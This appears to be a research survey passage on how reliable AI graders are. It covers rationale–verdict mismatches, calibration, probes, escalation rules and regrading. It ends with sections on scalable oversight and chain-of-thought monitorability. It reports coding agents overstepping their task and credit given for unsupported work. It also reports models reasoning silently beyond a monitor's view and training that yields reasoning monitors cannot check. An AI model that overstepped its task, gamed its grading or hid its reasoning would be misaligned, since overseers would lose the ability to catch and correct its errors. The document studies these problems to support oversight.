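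*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the rubric-grading study described earlier, audited the rationales and also checked the verdicts for consistency. The researchers ran the grader five times on the same set of answer-criterion combinations and compared the verdicts from all ten pairs of runs. They also tested whether verdicts changed when the instructions went from conservative to neutral or permissive.

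Average rates from such a study can't show whether the two problems occur together. If 10% of items have a contradictory rationale and 10% get a different verdict when graded again, the two groups could be the same items or entirely different ones. Finding out requires comparing the results item by item.

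## Whether a mismatch predicts a wrong grade

A mismatch is a good warning sign if grades with a mismatch are wrong more often than grades without one, and if a large share of all wrong grades have a mismatch. Mismatches can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Suppose that a grader gives 1,000 grades, 200 of them wrong, and that an auditor flags 40 mismatches, 20 of them on wrong grades.

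| | Wrong | Right | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Unflagged | 180 | 780 | 960 | 18.75% |

A flagged grade is much more likely to be wrong, but 90% of the errors have no flag. If people check all 40 flagged grades and correct the errors, accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Checking 40 grades at random would find about eight errors instead of 20, so checking the flagged grades is a good use of time. But the other 960 grades are only slightly more trustworthy for having no flag.

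Even if all 40 flagged grades had been wrong, the flags would have caught only 20% of the errors. The share of errors caught can't exceed the share of grades flagged divided by the error rate, so it is low when mismatches are rare and errors are common.

### Direct tests

A direct test needs both the auditor's flags and the correct verdicts for the same gradings, and few studies report how the two relate. The multilingual study by Mikhailov and colleagues comes closest. It uses an automatic check that infers a grader's verdict from its rationale alone. When the grader's verdict disagreed with human preferences, the check still inferred that verdict correctly 65.8% of the time. If every failure counted as a flag, about two-thirds of these verdicts would have gone unflagged.

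Many of those flags would also be the check's mistakes. Human readers of the smaller sample failed to recover about 14% of all verdicts and 13% of those that disagreed with human preferences, so a mismatch had no visible connection with a wrong verdict in that sample. But a few hundred rationales could be too few to show a modest difference, and a verdict that disagrees with human preferences isn't always wrong.

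Jin and Chen knew which programs were buggy and audited the rationales, but they don't report how many flags fell on wrong verdicts. Their totals do limit how many wrong verdicts the flags could have caught. On MBPP under the explain prompt, GPT-4o's few flags could have caught fewer than 3% of its wrong rejections. Gemini 2.0 Flash made roughly 240 errors on the same benchmark and received 141 flags, so about 100 errors had no flag even if every flag fell on an error.

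Some related evidence comes from models that answer questions instead of grading. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that the quality of a model's reasoning was essentially no guide to whether its prediction matched the court's decision. *ChainUQ* (2026), by contrast, treats a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer as grounds for lowering the model's confidence. In one of its examples, the reasoning drifts from describing a fellowship programme to a dictionary-style definition, and the method cuts the confidence sharply. Neither paper tests whether mismatches predict a grader's errors.

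### Why most errors leave no mismatch

An auditor compares the rationale with the verdict, so it will miss any mistake that affects both. In the light-travel problem from Sun and colleagues, for example, two gradings reached the right answer and scored 1.000 for supporting it, although one identified the wrong conversion and the other called the five-minute figure factually correct.

A grader that accepts the five-minute figure as true could just as easily choose the wrong answer and write a rationale that fully supports that choice. The edited gradings in the same study are consistent with this, since the support score caught nearly all the reversed verdicts but only 19.5% of the invented evidence.

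An auditor who looks for mismatches can also miss errors of judgment. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures by coding agents from 1 to 10. In one session, an agent ran a full production pipeline when its task was only to fix a bug and write tests. The reference severity was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2. It recognised the violation but reasoned that it had "only trivial benign impact". That reasoning fits a score of 2, so there is no mismatch to find.

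A simple model shows when mismatches should be most useful. Suppose that there are two possible verdicts and each rationale clearly favours one. It favours the right one with probability $a$, and the verdict contradicts it with probability $c$, independently of whether it is right. The error rate is then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = (1-a)(1-c) + a\,c$$

The first term covers errors where the verdict follows a bad rationale, and the second covers errors where it contradicts a good one. A perfect auditor of contradictions catches only the second kind. If $a$ is 0.80 and $c$ is 0.03, the error rate is 19.4% + 2.4% = 21.8%, and the auditor catches 11% of the errors. If $a$ rises to 0.98, the error rate falls to about 4.9%, and the auditor catches 60% of the errors. Checking for contradictions should therefore help most with graders that reason well, because more of their errors are verdicts that contradict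 good rationales.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Confidence has an advantage over a mismatch flag because it can rank every grade. Suppose the 200 grades with the lowest confidence in the opening example include 100 errors. People checking these grades would find errors at the same 50% rate as with the flagged ones, but they would catch half of all the errors instead of a tenth.

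Graders' confidence is often far too high. A common measure is *expected calibration error*, which sorts $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports errors of 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o, depending on how confidence was measured, and 65 to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly had confidence levels between 90% and 100%, but their accuracy was well below that.

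A grader's confidence can help find errors even when it is poorly calibrated. A grader that is 99% confident when it is right and 95% confident when it is wrong is badly calibrated on its wrong verdicts, but its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones perfectly. Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which verdicts to check, as when a grader is 80% confident in every verdict and right 80% of the time. Developers can correct confidence levels using labelled examples, but the correction may not work on other tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of graders' confidence had not tested whether corrections transfer between tasks.

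Token probabilities can reveal some contradictions without an auditor. If the model concludes in its rationale that the total is wrong and then gives "yes" a probability of 3%, a "yes" verdict is suspicious. Choosing the most likely verdict instead of sampling one would prevent this error. But if the model gives "yes" a probability of 97% after the same rationale, the probability looks normal and only an auditor would notice the contradiction.

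### How written reasoning changes confidence

Reasoning first often pushes the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1, as the experiments on averaging over rationales showed, which can leave little information for ranking the verdicts. Reasoning's effect on calibration seems to vary. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites one study in which reasoning improved calibration on average, and another in which reasoning models often stayed overconfident and sometimes got worse with deeper reasoning.

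The paper itself is about detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. Reasoning improved overall accuracy on these tasks, but it could reduce the share of problems caught when false alarms had to be very rare. Monitoring systems often have to keep false alarms that rare because people can review only so many alerts.

The reasoning behind an answer can also mislead a grader. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared graders that saw only an answer with graders that also saw its reasoning. In one test, about 36% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B passed 63.8% of them without the reasoning and 93.6% with it, and its agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. Qwen3-32B already passed 90.2% without the reasoning, so adding it made little difference.

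### Spread and internal activations

Grading an answer repeatedly can reveal uncertainty that a single verdict doesn't show. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 graders rate answers ten times each. The most stable graders gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40% to 50% of the time. A wide spread of ratings suggests that an answer is hard to grade, but the repeat checks showed that a narrow spread doesn't prove the grade is accurate.

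Girrbach and colleagues also tried to get more information from a single grading. They compared ordinary ratings with three alternatives:

- the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, described earlier
- the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good
- a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the grader's internal activations

The first two generally matched or beat ordinary ratings at picking the better of two answers, by up to 5 percentage points on average. But the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 and correlated less well with reference ratings. Probes helped when the token probabilities were unreliable, as with Qwen3-14B's weighted ratings.

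Probes can also recover the right verdict when a grader gives the wrong one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar, whose adversarial questions make the worse answer look better. The graders' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. A probe trained on their activations reached 84.6%.

Much of that gain came from surface features. On this benchmark, choosing the shorter answer gives the right result 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% it reached with shuffled labels. The gain also varied between benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the main probe scored 54.0%, slightly less than the 54.5% from averaging the grader's verdicts over both orders. Probes gave no advantage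 when graders scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

Mukherjee and Sitaram report that the probe's signal can also flag likely errors. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses probes to estimate a grader's uncertainty without extra samples. Both approaches need access to the model's internal activations, which outside users don't have for most commercial models. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the grader used it, a question Mukherjee and Sitaram explicitly leave open.

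### Conformal sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single score with a set of plausible ones. Suppose that a grader scores summaries from 1 to 5 and the set should contain the human score 90% of the time. The method works as follows:

1. Collect, for example, 99 summaries with human scores.
2. For each one, measure how badly the human score fits the grader's output, such as how unlikely the grader considered that score.
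3. Sort these 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new summary, keep every score from 1 to 5 whose misfit is no greater than the threshold.

If the new summaries resemble the original 99, the set will contain the human score at least 90% of the time on average, though this isn't guaranteed for each summary. A wide set can serve as a warning, because it means the method couldn't rule out many scores.

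In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found a correlation of 0.576 between the width of these sets and the reliability measure they used, across 1,918 cases. Widths from different graders also correlated with one another, at 0.32 to 0.38, which suggests that width partly reflects how hard a document is to grade.

The sets were often too wide to be much help. They contained about 3.0 of the five scores for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency, where they ruled out almost nothing. The large differences in width between criteria may also explain some of the 0.576 correlation, if the calculation pooled the criteria as well as the graders.

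### Trusting the rationale over the verdict

When there are only two possible verdicts and a grader's verdict contradicts its rationale, exactly one of the two is right. Reversing such verdicts therefore helps only if the rationale is right in more than half of these cases. If the 40 flags in the opening example were all contradictions of this kind, reversing the verdicts would fix 20 errors and create 20 new ones.

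There is little evidence on whether a grader's reasoning or its verdict is usually right when the two disagree. Among models that answer questions, Cao and colleagues found that the answer was more often correct when it disagreed with the reasoning, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite in Video-R1.

The code-review results suggest that whether to follow the verdict or the rationale depends on the grader. When Gemini contradicted itself, it mostly accepted programs that it had faulted in its rationale. Jin and Chen's error rates imply that only about one in eight of the programs it accepted was buggy. Unless the contradictions were concentrated on the buggy programs, following the rationale would replace mostly correct verdicts with wrong ones. GPT-4o mostly contradicted itself when rejecting programs, and about 43% of its rejections were wrong, so the odds that a rejection was correct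 were close to even before considering the contradiction.

When a verdict is unsupported, the rationale is too vague to imply a different verdict that could replace it, so a person or another model has to grade the answer again.

### Regrading with another model

In a test on 2,904 coding-agent sessions with planted failures, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that a second call to a different model was almost always better than another call to the same one. Calling the same model again leaves its bias in place, whereas different models' biases can partly cancel. "Calibration" here means how closely a model's severity scores match the reference scores, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

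The strongest single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference severities. Averaging its scores with GPT-5.5's raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These gains are small and probably somewhat overstated, since Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same data it used to evaluate them. Models from the same company also made similar mistakes, with error correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so a second grader from the same family may repeat the first one's error.

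Built-in thinking improved the rank correlations of small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but made little difference to the strongest ones. The output format already required a detailed rationale, which may have provided most of the same benefit. However, the average length of a model's rationales had almost no correlation with the quality of its scores.

The main weakness is that the reference scores came from a pipeline of language models. The researchers told the pipeline which failure they had planted, and it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed. Still, a grader could score well by sharing the pipeline's biases.

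Confident errors are especially hard to catch by regrading, because a second model will often agree with them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took the 12 most confident errors that Jev, the specialised grading model, made on each of seven sets of answers. Three language-model graders then judged the same 84 cases. They repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

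### Checking against outside evidence

A second grader is more useful when it has a specific problem to investigate. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks involving files and software tools, and a grader helped score 4,096 of the 9,218 runs. Simple rules flagged 182 positive scores for runs that showed suspiciously little evidence of work, such as those that never wrote a file. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed the instructions, the agent's actions, the final files and the original rationale. It judged 143 of the scores unsupported, and the researchers set them to zero.

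The most common problem, with 86 cases, was that an agent repeated the same steps without progress but still received credit. In another 26 cases, the grader mistook information in its rubric for the agent's work. For example, one agent wrongly reported no anomalies in a table, but the grader, which had the reference answer, wrote that the agent had correctly identified both. The rationale supported the high score, so an auditor that saw only the rationale and the score would have passed the grade.

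On 100 runs that people scored independently, the audit cut the average error from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit across all 4,096 runs must be smaller, because setting 143 scores to zero can lower the average error by at most 143/4,096, or about 0.035. The audit looked only for undeserved credit, so it could not correct scores that were too low.

Jin and Chen use a different kind of evidence. Their full prompt asks the grader to fix any program it rejects, and their filter then runs both the original and the fixed version. It uses the benchmark's tests and additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. There are four main outcomes:

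| Original program | Fixed program | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Return to the benchmark tests and let the grader try again, up to twice |

Across five graders, the filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It sometimes let more buggy programs through. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0% to 1.8%.

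The filter runs on every rejection that comes with a fix, whether or not the rationale contradicts the verdict, so it covers many more cases than a mismatch flag. On MBPP, it reduced GPT-4o's wrong rejections from 88.7% of correct programs to 40.0%. The auditor raised too few flags to have corrected nearly as many.

But the filter uses the benchmark's tests, and a code reviewer often has no such tests. The benchmark's tests already separate most correct programs from buggy ones, so anyone who has them could test the program without a grader. The results don't show how well the filter would work with only the tests that GPT-4o writes.

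### Escalation rules with guarantees

People can't check every grade, so a practical system needs a rule for deciding which ones to escalate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed one in *Trust or Escalate*. It accepts a verdict only when the grader's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the case goes to a stronger, more expensive model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

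To set a threshold, researchers need gradings with human labels. Suppose the error rate among accepted verdicts should be at most 10%, and a proposed threshold accepts 300 labelled gradings, 20 of them wrong, for an observed error rate of 6.7%. Under the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard statistical bound, the true rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the threshold passes. With only 30 accepted gradings and two errors, the observed rate is the same but the bound is about 19.5%, so the threshold fails. Trying many thresholds on the same data requires a further correction.

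On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it had to judge every pair. Jung and colleagues built a system that guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the pairs, even though it used much cheaper models such as Mistral-7B for some of them. Under that guarantee, nearly one in five of the system's verdicts could still disagree with people.

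Such a rule could use a mismatch flag as one input, for example by lowering the confidence of any verdict the auditor flags. The labelled gradings would then show whether the flag lets the system accept more verdicts at the same error rate, which it can do only if mismatches predict errors.

Later methods mostly change how the system measures confidence or what it does with uncertain cases. *SCOPE* (2026) combines the grader's preferences from both answer orders, so that order affects its confidence less. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) retrieves evidence for uncertain cases and grades them again before abstaining. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) uses several graders. When they aren't confident enough, it returns both answers without choosing or sends them to a person. All of these methods accept fewer verdicts to reduce errors,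 so they will leave many cases undecided if the grader's confidence is uninformative.

The guarantees apply to the error rate over many verdicts, not to any one of them, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against reading them as certificates of correctness. The guarantees also depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones, which may stop being true when the model under evaluation changes. AI agents often attempt each task several times, and five attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at five different tasks. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a guarantee calculated without accounting for this can understate the system's error rate.

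## What mismatches mean for human oversight of AI

Sending an uncertain grade to a person helps only if the person can judge the work better than the grader can. For a short program, they usually can. For a research report that cites a hundred sources, the person may lack the time or expertise to check everything, and will probably go by whether the grader's rationale sounds right. *Scalable oversight* methods try to make supervision reliable in such cases, often with help from AI.

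Much of this work assumes that evaluating the help is easier than evaluating the original task, an assumption Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. In the shopping problem, the rationale "100 + 90 + 90 is 280, so the total of 295 is wrong" leaves the overseer with one sum to check.

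### What each failure does to an overseer

A contradiction does the least damage if the overseer reads the rationale, because they can see that something is wrong and know which claim to check. An unsupported verdict is also visible, but it gives the overseer nothing specific to check.

An unfaithful rationale is harder to deal with because every statement in it may be true. In the earlier example of the weak student, the overseer would check the sum and approve the correct verdict. The harm comes later, when the overseer expects the grader to treat all students alike. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, distinguishes checking an explanation's statements from testing whether they determined the answer. An overseer who just reads the explanation can do only the first.

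Checks on verdicts don't detect spurious correctness, but reading the rationale may mislead an overseer. If the grader correctly rejects 295 but gives "2 × 45 is 80" as its reason, a careful overseer will notice the error and may overturn the verdict.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that experiments on scalable oversight have mostly measured whether a judge reaches the right yes-or-no decision, and much less often whether the judge found the real flaw. They argue that without that information, it is hard to be confident that a method will keep working on other problems. Their five datasets cover subjects including medicine, mathematics and coding, and pair long solutions with expert notes on specific errors.

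### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A grader's score can be better than its explanation. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by training the same models to judge whether an answer had a flaw and to write a critique pointing one out. Anything a model had learned about flaws was therefore available, in principle, for both tasks. Most of the work used summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as "Summarize the story's setting".

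To compare the two abilities, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and then chose between them in two ways:

- **Detection.** They kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique.** The model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

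They then measured how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary one from the same model. Choosing at random wins 50% of the time, counting ties as half a win. A perfect choice between two answers wins 75% when the comparison is with one of the two at random, because half the time it is the same answer and half the time it is a worse one:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$$

If detection produced a win rate of 64% and critiques 58%, the gap would be 6 points. A positive gap means the model's judgment contains useful information that its critiques don't convey.

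Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, and a negative one for addition and reading comprehension. As models became more capable, the gap on summaries stayed about the same, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The models date from 2022 and were trained without reinforcement learning, so the gap may be very different today.

It is also unclear how much of the gap came from flaws that the model had recognised but not stated. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might identify a summary's writer from the style and guess that this writer tends to make mistakes. It would then have detected a risk without finding any particular flaw. On the other hand, the measured gap could be too small, because people checked the critiques, which gave the critique method some help that detection didn't get.

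If a grader has found a factual error but doesn't mention it, better training could improve the rationale. But if its verdict comes from a statistical pattern, the only accurate rationale may be that answers like this one tend to be worse. A prompt that demands specific reasons could then lead the grader to invent them.

Requiring good reasons could make some verdicts worse. Recchia and colleagues describe a model that has to predict the next word in a document and defend its prediction in a debate. The model may have a good sense of the most likely word but find another one easier to defend, so the debate could reward it for giving the less accurate answer. A grader could face the same problem under R-Align's reward, because it gains nothing from a correct verdict if it can't state the decisive reason.

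A model's final answer can also omit a problem that its reasoning identified. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether models object to a faulty premise when asked for a recommendation. In 21% of responses from seven reasoning models (6,625 of 31,172), the reasoning identified the faulty premise but the final answer didn't mention it. The benchmark reports a "critique suppression rate" of 27%, which apparently counts only responses whose reasoning identified the problem. These models were not graders, but an overseer who saw only a grader's final explanation would miss omissions of this kind.

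### Later work on critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers into making mistakes. Teams of people and model critics caught about as many bugs as the models alone and invented fewer.

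There is some evidence that even weak models can find errors easily. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdict in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. All eight models had agreement rates between 88% and 96%. However, these are raw rates, so a critic that always reports an error will score well if most of the answers it criticises are wrong.

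Agreement on the verdict is also weak evidence of the critique's quality. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier benchmark for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct, and instead tests whether critiques lead to better solutions. *Critique-RL* (2025) gives an example from training. After a first stage that taught a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, the model detected an error but gave poor advice, and the revised answer was still wrong. After a second stage that rewarded helpful critiques, the model detected the same error and its advice led to a correct answer.

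### Whether rationales inform people or only persuade them

A rationale that makes people agree with an AI grader more often will raise their accuracy when the grader is usually right, even if they learn nothing from it. To tell whether a rationale informs people or only persuades them, researchers need to look at the cases where the grader is wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) makes this possible. People received predictions from a model that was right 60% of the time, along with different kinds of support. The table shows how often they reached the right answer.

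| Support | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | Above 87% | Below 50% | 72.5% |

The paper reports that people corrected fewer than half of the model's errors even when they had the language model's explanations. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, so they must have been right in at least (0.725 − 0.4 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 87.5% of the cases where the model was right.

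People corrected more of the model's errors with these explanations than with any other kind of support. This suggests that the explanations informed people as well as persuading them, because persuasion alone would have lowered accuracy when the model was wrong. People still missed more than half of the errors, yet they gave the explanations an average trust rating of 4.45, the highest in the study. The published statistics suggest the study had only about 80 participants.

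*LLM4Trust* (2026) tested 20 volunteers on 12 questions about whether to trust something and reports that explanations raised accuracy by about 29% and confidence by about 25%. These averages don't show what happened when an explanation was wrong, which is the case that matters most to an overseer.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) provides clearer evidence of persuasion. It collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to common-sense questions. Model-written arguments for or against an answer shifted the ratings, sometimes towards implausible answers. People presumably knew enough about these everyday topics to resist a bad argument, while an overseer reading about an unfamiliar proof or drug trial has less knowledge to rely on.

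Replacing the human overseer with another model doesn't avoid the problem. Models reacted more strongly to the arguments than people did. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) changed only the explanations accompanying answers to questions about images. The explanations affected the graders' verdicts by amounts that varied with the grader and the dataset.

Saunders and colleagues tested more directly whether critiques help oversight. People wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had planted. Other people then looked for problems, with or without eight critiques from a model. Those with the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without (standard error 5 points each). The summaries' writers considered about the same share of the criticisms valid, 71% with help and 73% without. That share would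 probably have fallen if people had simply accepted whatever the model suggested.

Even so, people with help missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The task was also fairly easy to check without help, so the result may not hold for work that people can't check on their own.

### Graders of research agents

Research agents do work that is closer to the kind that needs this oversight. They search for sources, use tools over many steps and write long reports. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders notice failures in this process. The researchers used a language model to insert one specific failure into each record of an agent's work, leaving the rest unchanged. The test includes 140 failures in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports. Two annotators checked that each edited version contained the intended failure and that the original didn't.

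Fourteen graders then scored the original and edited versions separately. A grader succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows results for six graders, including the best in each column.

| Grader | Reasoning | Tool use | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
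| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

Ties count against a grader, so it can score below 50% without doing worse than guessing. Qwen3-32B probably gave most pairs of reasoning records the same score. For an overseer, though, such a tie means that the grader missed the failure or that the failure didn't affect the score.

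Some failures were much easier to detect than others. Judging from the percentages, GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 structural errors in tool use but only 20 of 54 errors of "groundedness", which broadly concern whether the agent's work is based on the evidence. An overseer who can't read all the sources needs help catching groundedness errors in particular.

Graders did much better when they assessed individual steps or passages than when they scored everything at once. GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. But graders were better at noticing some problems, such as a report drifting off topic, when they saw the whole text. Asking for written reasoning mainly helped stronger graders with final reports, and had mixed effects when they assessed the process.

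*Time to REFLECT* doesn't report the graders' rationales, but most of these oversights probably left no mismatch for an auditor to find. The graders all predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Training on the flag

The argument against penalising graders for mismatches that an auditor flags is that a grader can remove a contradiction without grading any better. In the earlier example of 1,000 grades, 200 are wrong and 40 are flagged, and half of the flagged grades are wrong. People can reduce the errors to 180 by reviewing the flagged grades.

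Now suppose the developer trains the grader until the flags disappear. If the grader learns to rewrite its rationales to fit its verdicts, it will still make 200 errors, but people will no longer have the flags that helped them find 20 of those errors. If it instead changes the flagged verdicts to fit its rationales, the total can also stay at 200, because new errors can offset the corrections. In both cases, the mismatch rate falls from 4% to zero, while the number of errors left after human review rises from 180 to 200.

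*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' visible reasoning for signs of danger, similarly warns that directly rewarding certain kinds of reasoning in training might make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. It adds that even without such rewards, developers who repeatedly use a monitor to find problems and then change the training may end up selecting models whose problems the monitor can't detect. Discarding graders that often contradict themselves could have the same effect, even if flagged contradictions never affect a reward.

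The main counterargument is that supervising rationales has improved more than the rationales themselves. Training with Lai and colleagues' graders, which had to name the decisive reason, produced better models than training with graders rewarded for verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit in creative writing. The position paper also accepts that supervising reasoning could make models reason more safely and help with tasks that are hard to evaluate.

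These results don't really contradict the argument, because the rewards compared the grader's reasons with outside references. A grader couldn't earn them just by making its rationale and verdict agree. The results support rewarding graders for finding real flaws, but provide little evidence about rewarding them for avoiding flags. A developer who uses both kinds of reward would be wise to keep at least one mismatch check out of training and model selection, so it remains an independent warning.

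Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. It needs neither references nor a monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. Reasoning and output also became more consistent.

It is less clear that this would work for graders. The measure of informativeness is *mutual information*, which for a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$ on a given input $\xi$ is

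$$I(r; v \mid \xi) = H(v \mid \xi) - H(v \mid r, \xi)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the verdict in bits, first without the rationale and then with it. If a grader is equally likely to choose A or B, the uncertainty is one bit, and the sentence "Response A is better" can remove all of it. A grader could therefore get the maximum reward without giving any reasons. A long answer is much harder to predict from one sentence, so the same reward should encourage more substantial reasoning on tasks that call for long answers.

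### Reasoning that never reaches the page

An overseer who relies on a grader's rationale needs the grader to do at least some of its reasoning in writing, which models increasingly don't have to do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

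One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants or agents, can do more without visible reasoning when they predict text better. Some changes in architecture also increase this ability. The researchers therefore expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence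 of the same relationship.

None of this work measured graders, but it bears on them fairly directly. Checking whether 100 + 90 + 90 makes 295 is far easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model can reach many verdicts before it writes anything. Its rationale may then be unfaithful even if it is accurate and matches the verdict. Mismatch rates could fall as this becomes more common, since a capable model should easily be able to write an explanation that fits its verdict.

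*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two other measures. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. The paper treats both as separate from faithfulness and from consistency between reasoning and output. A one-line rationale can be legible and consistent with its verdict but have poor coverage, so falling coverage could indicate a problem that mismatch rates don't show.

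Even when a model reasons in writing, the overseer may not see the text. Yu and colleagues distinguish between systems that show the full reasoning, only a summary, or none of it. A summary can help someone check an answer, but it can't show what happened in the steps it leaves out. Yu and colleagues recommend recording those steps as unknown and not counting them in the model's favour.
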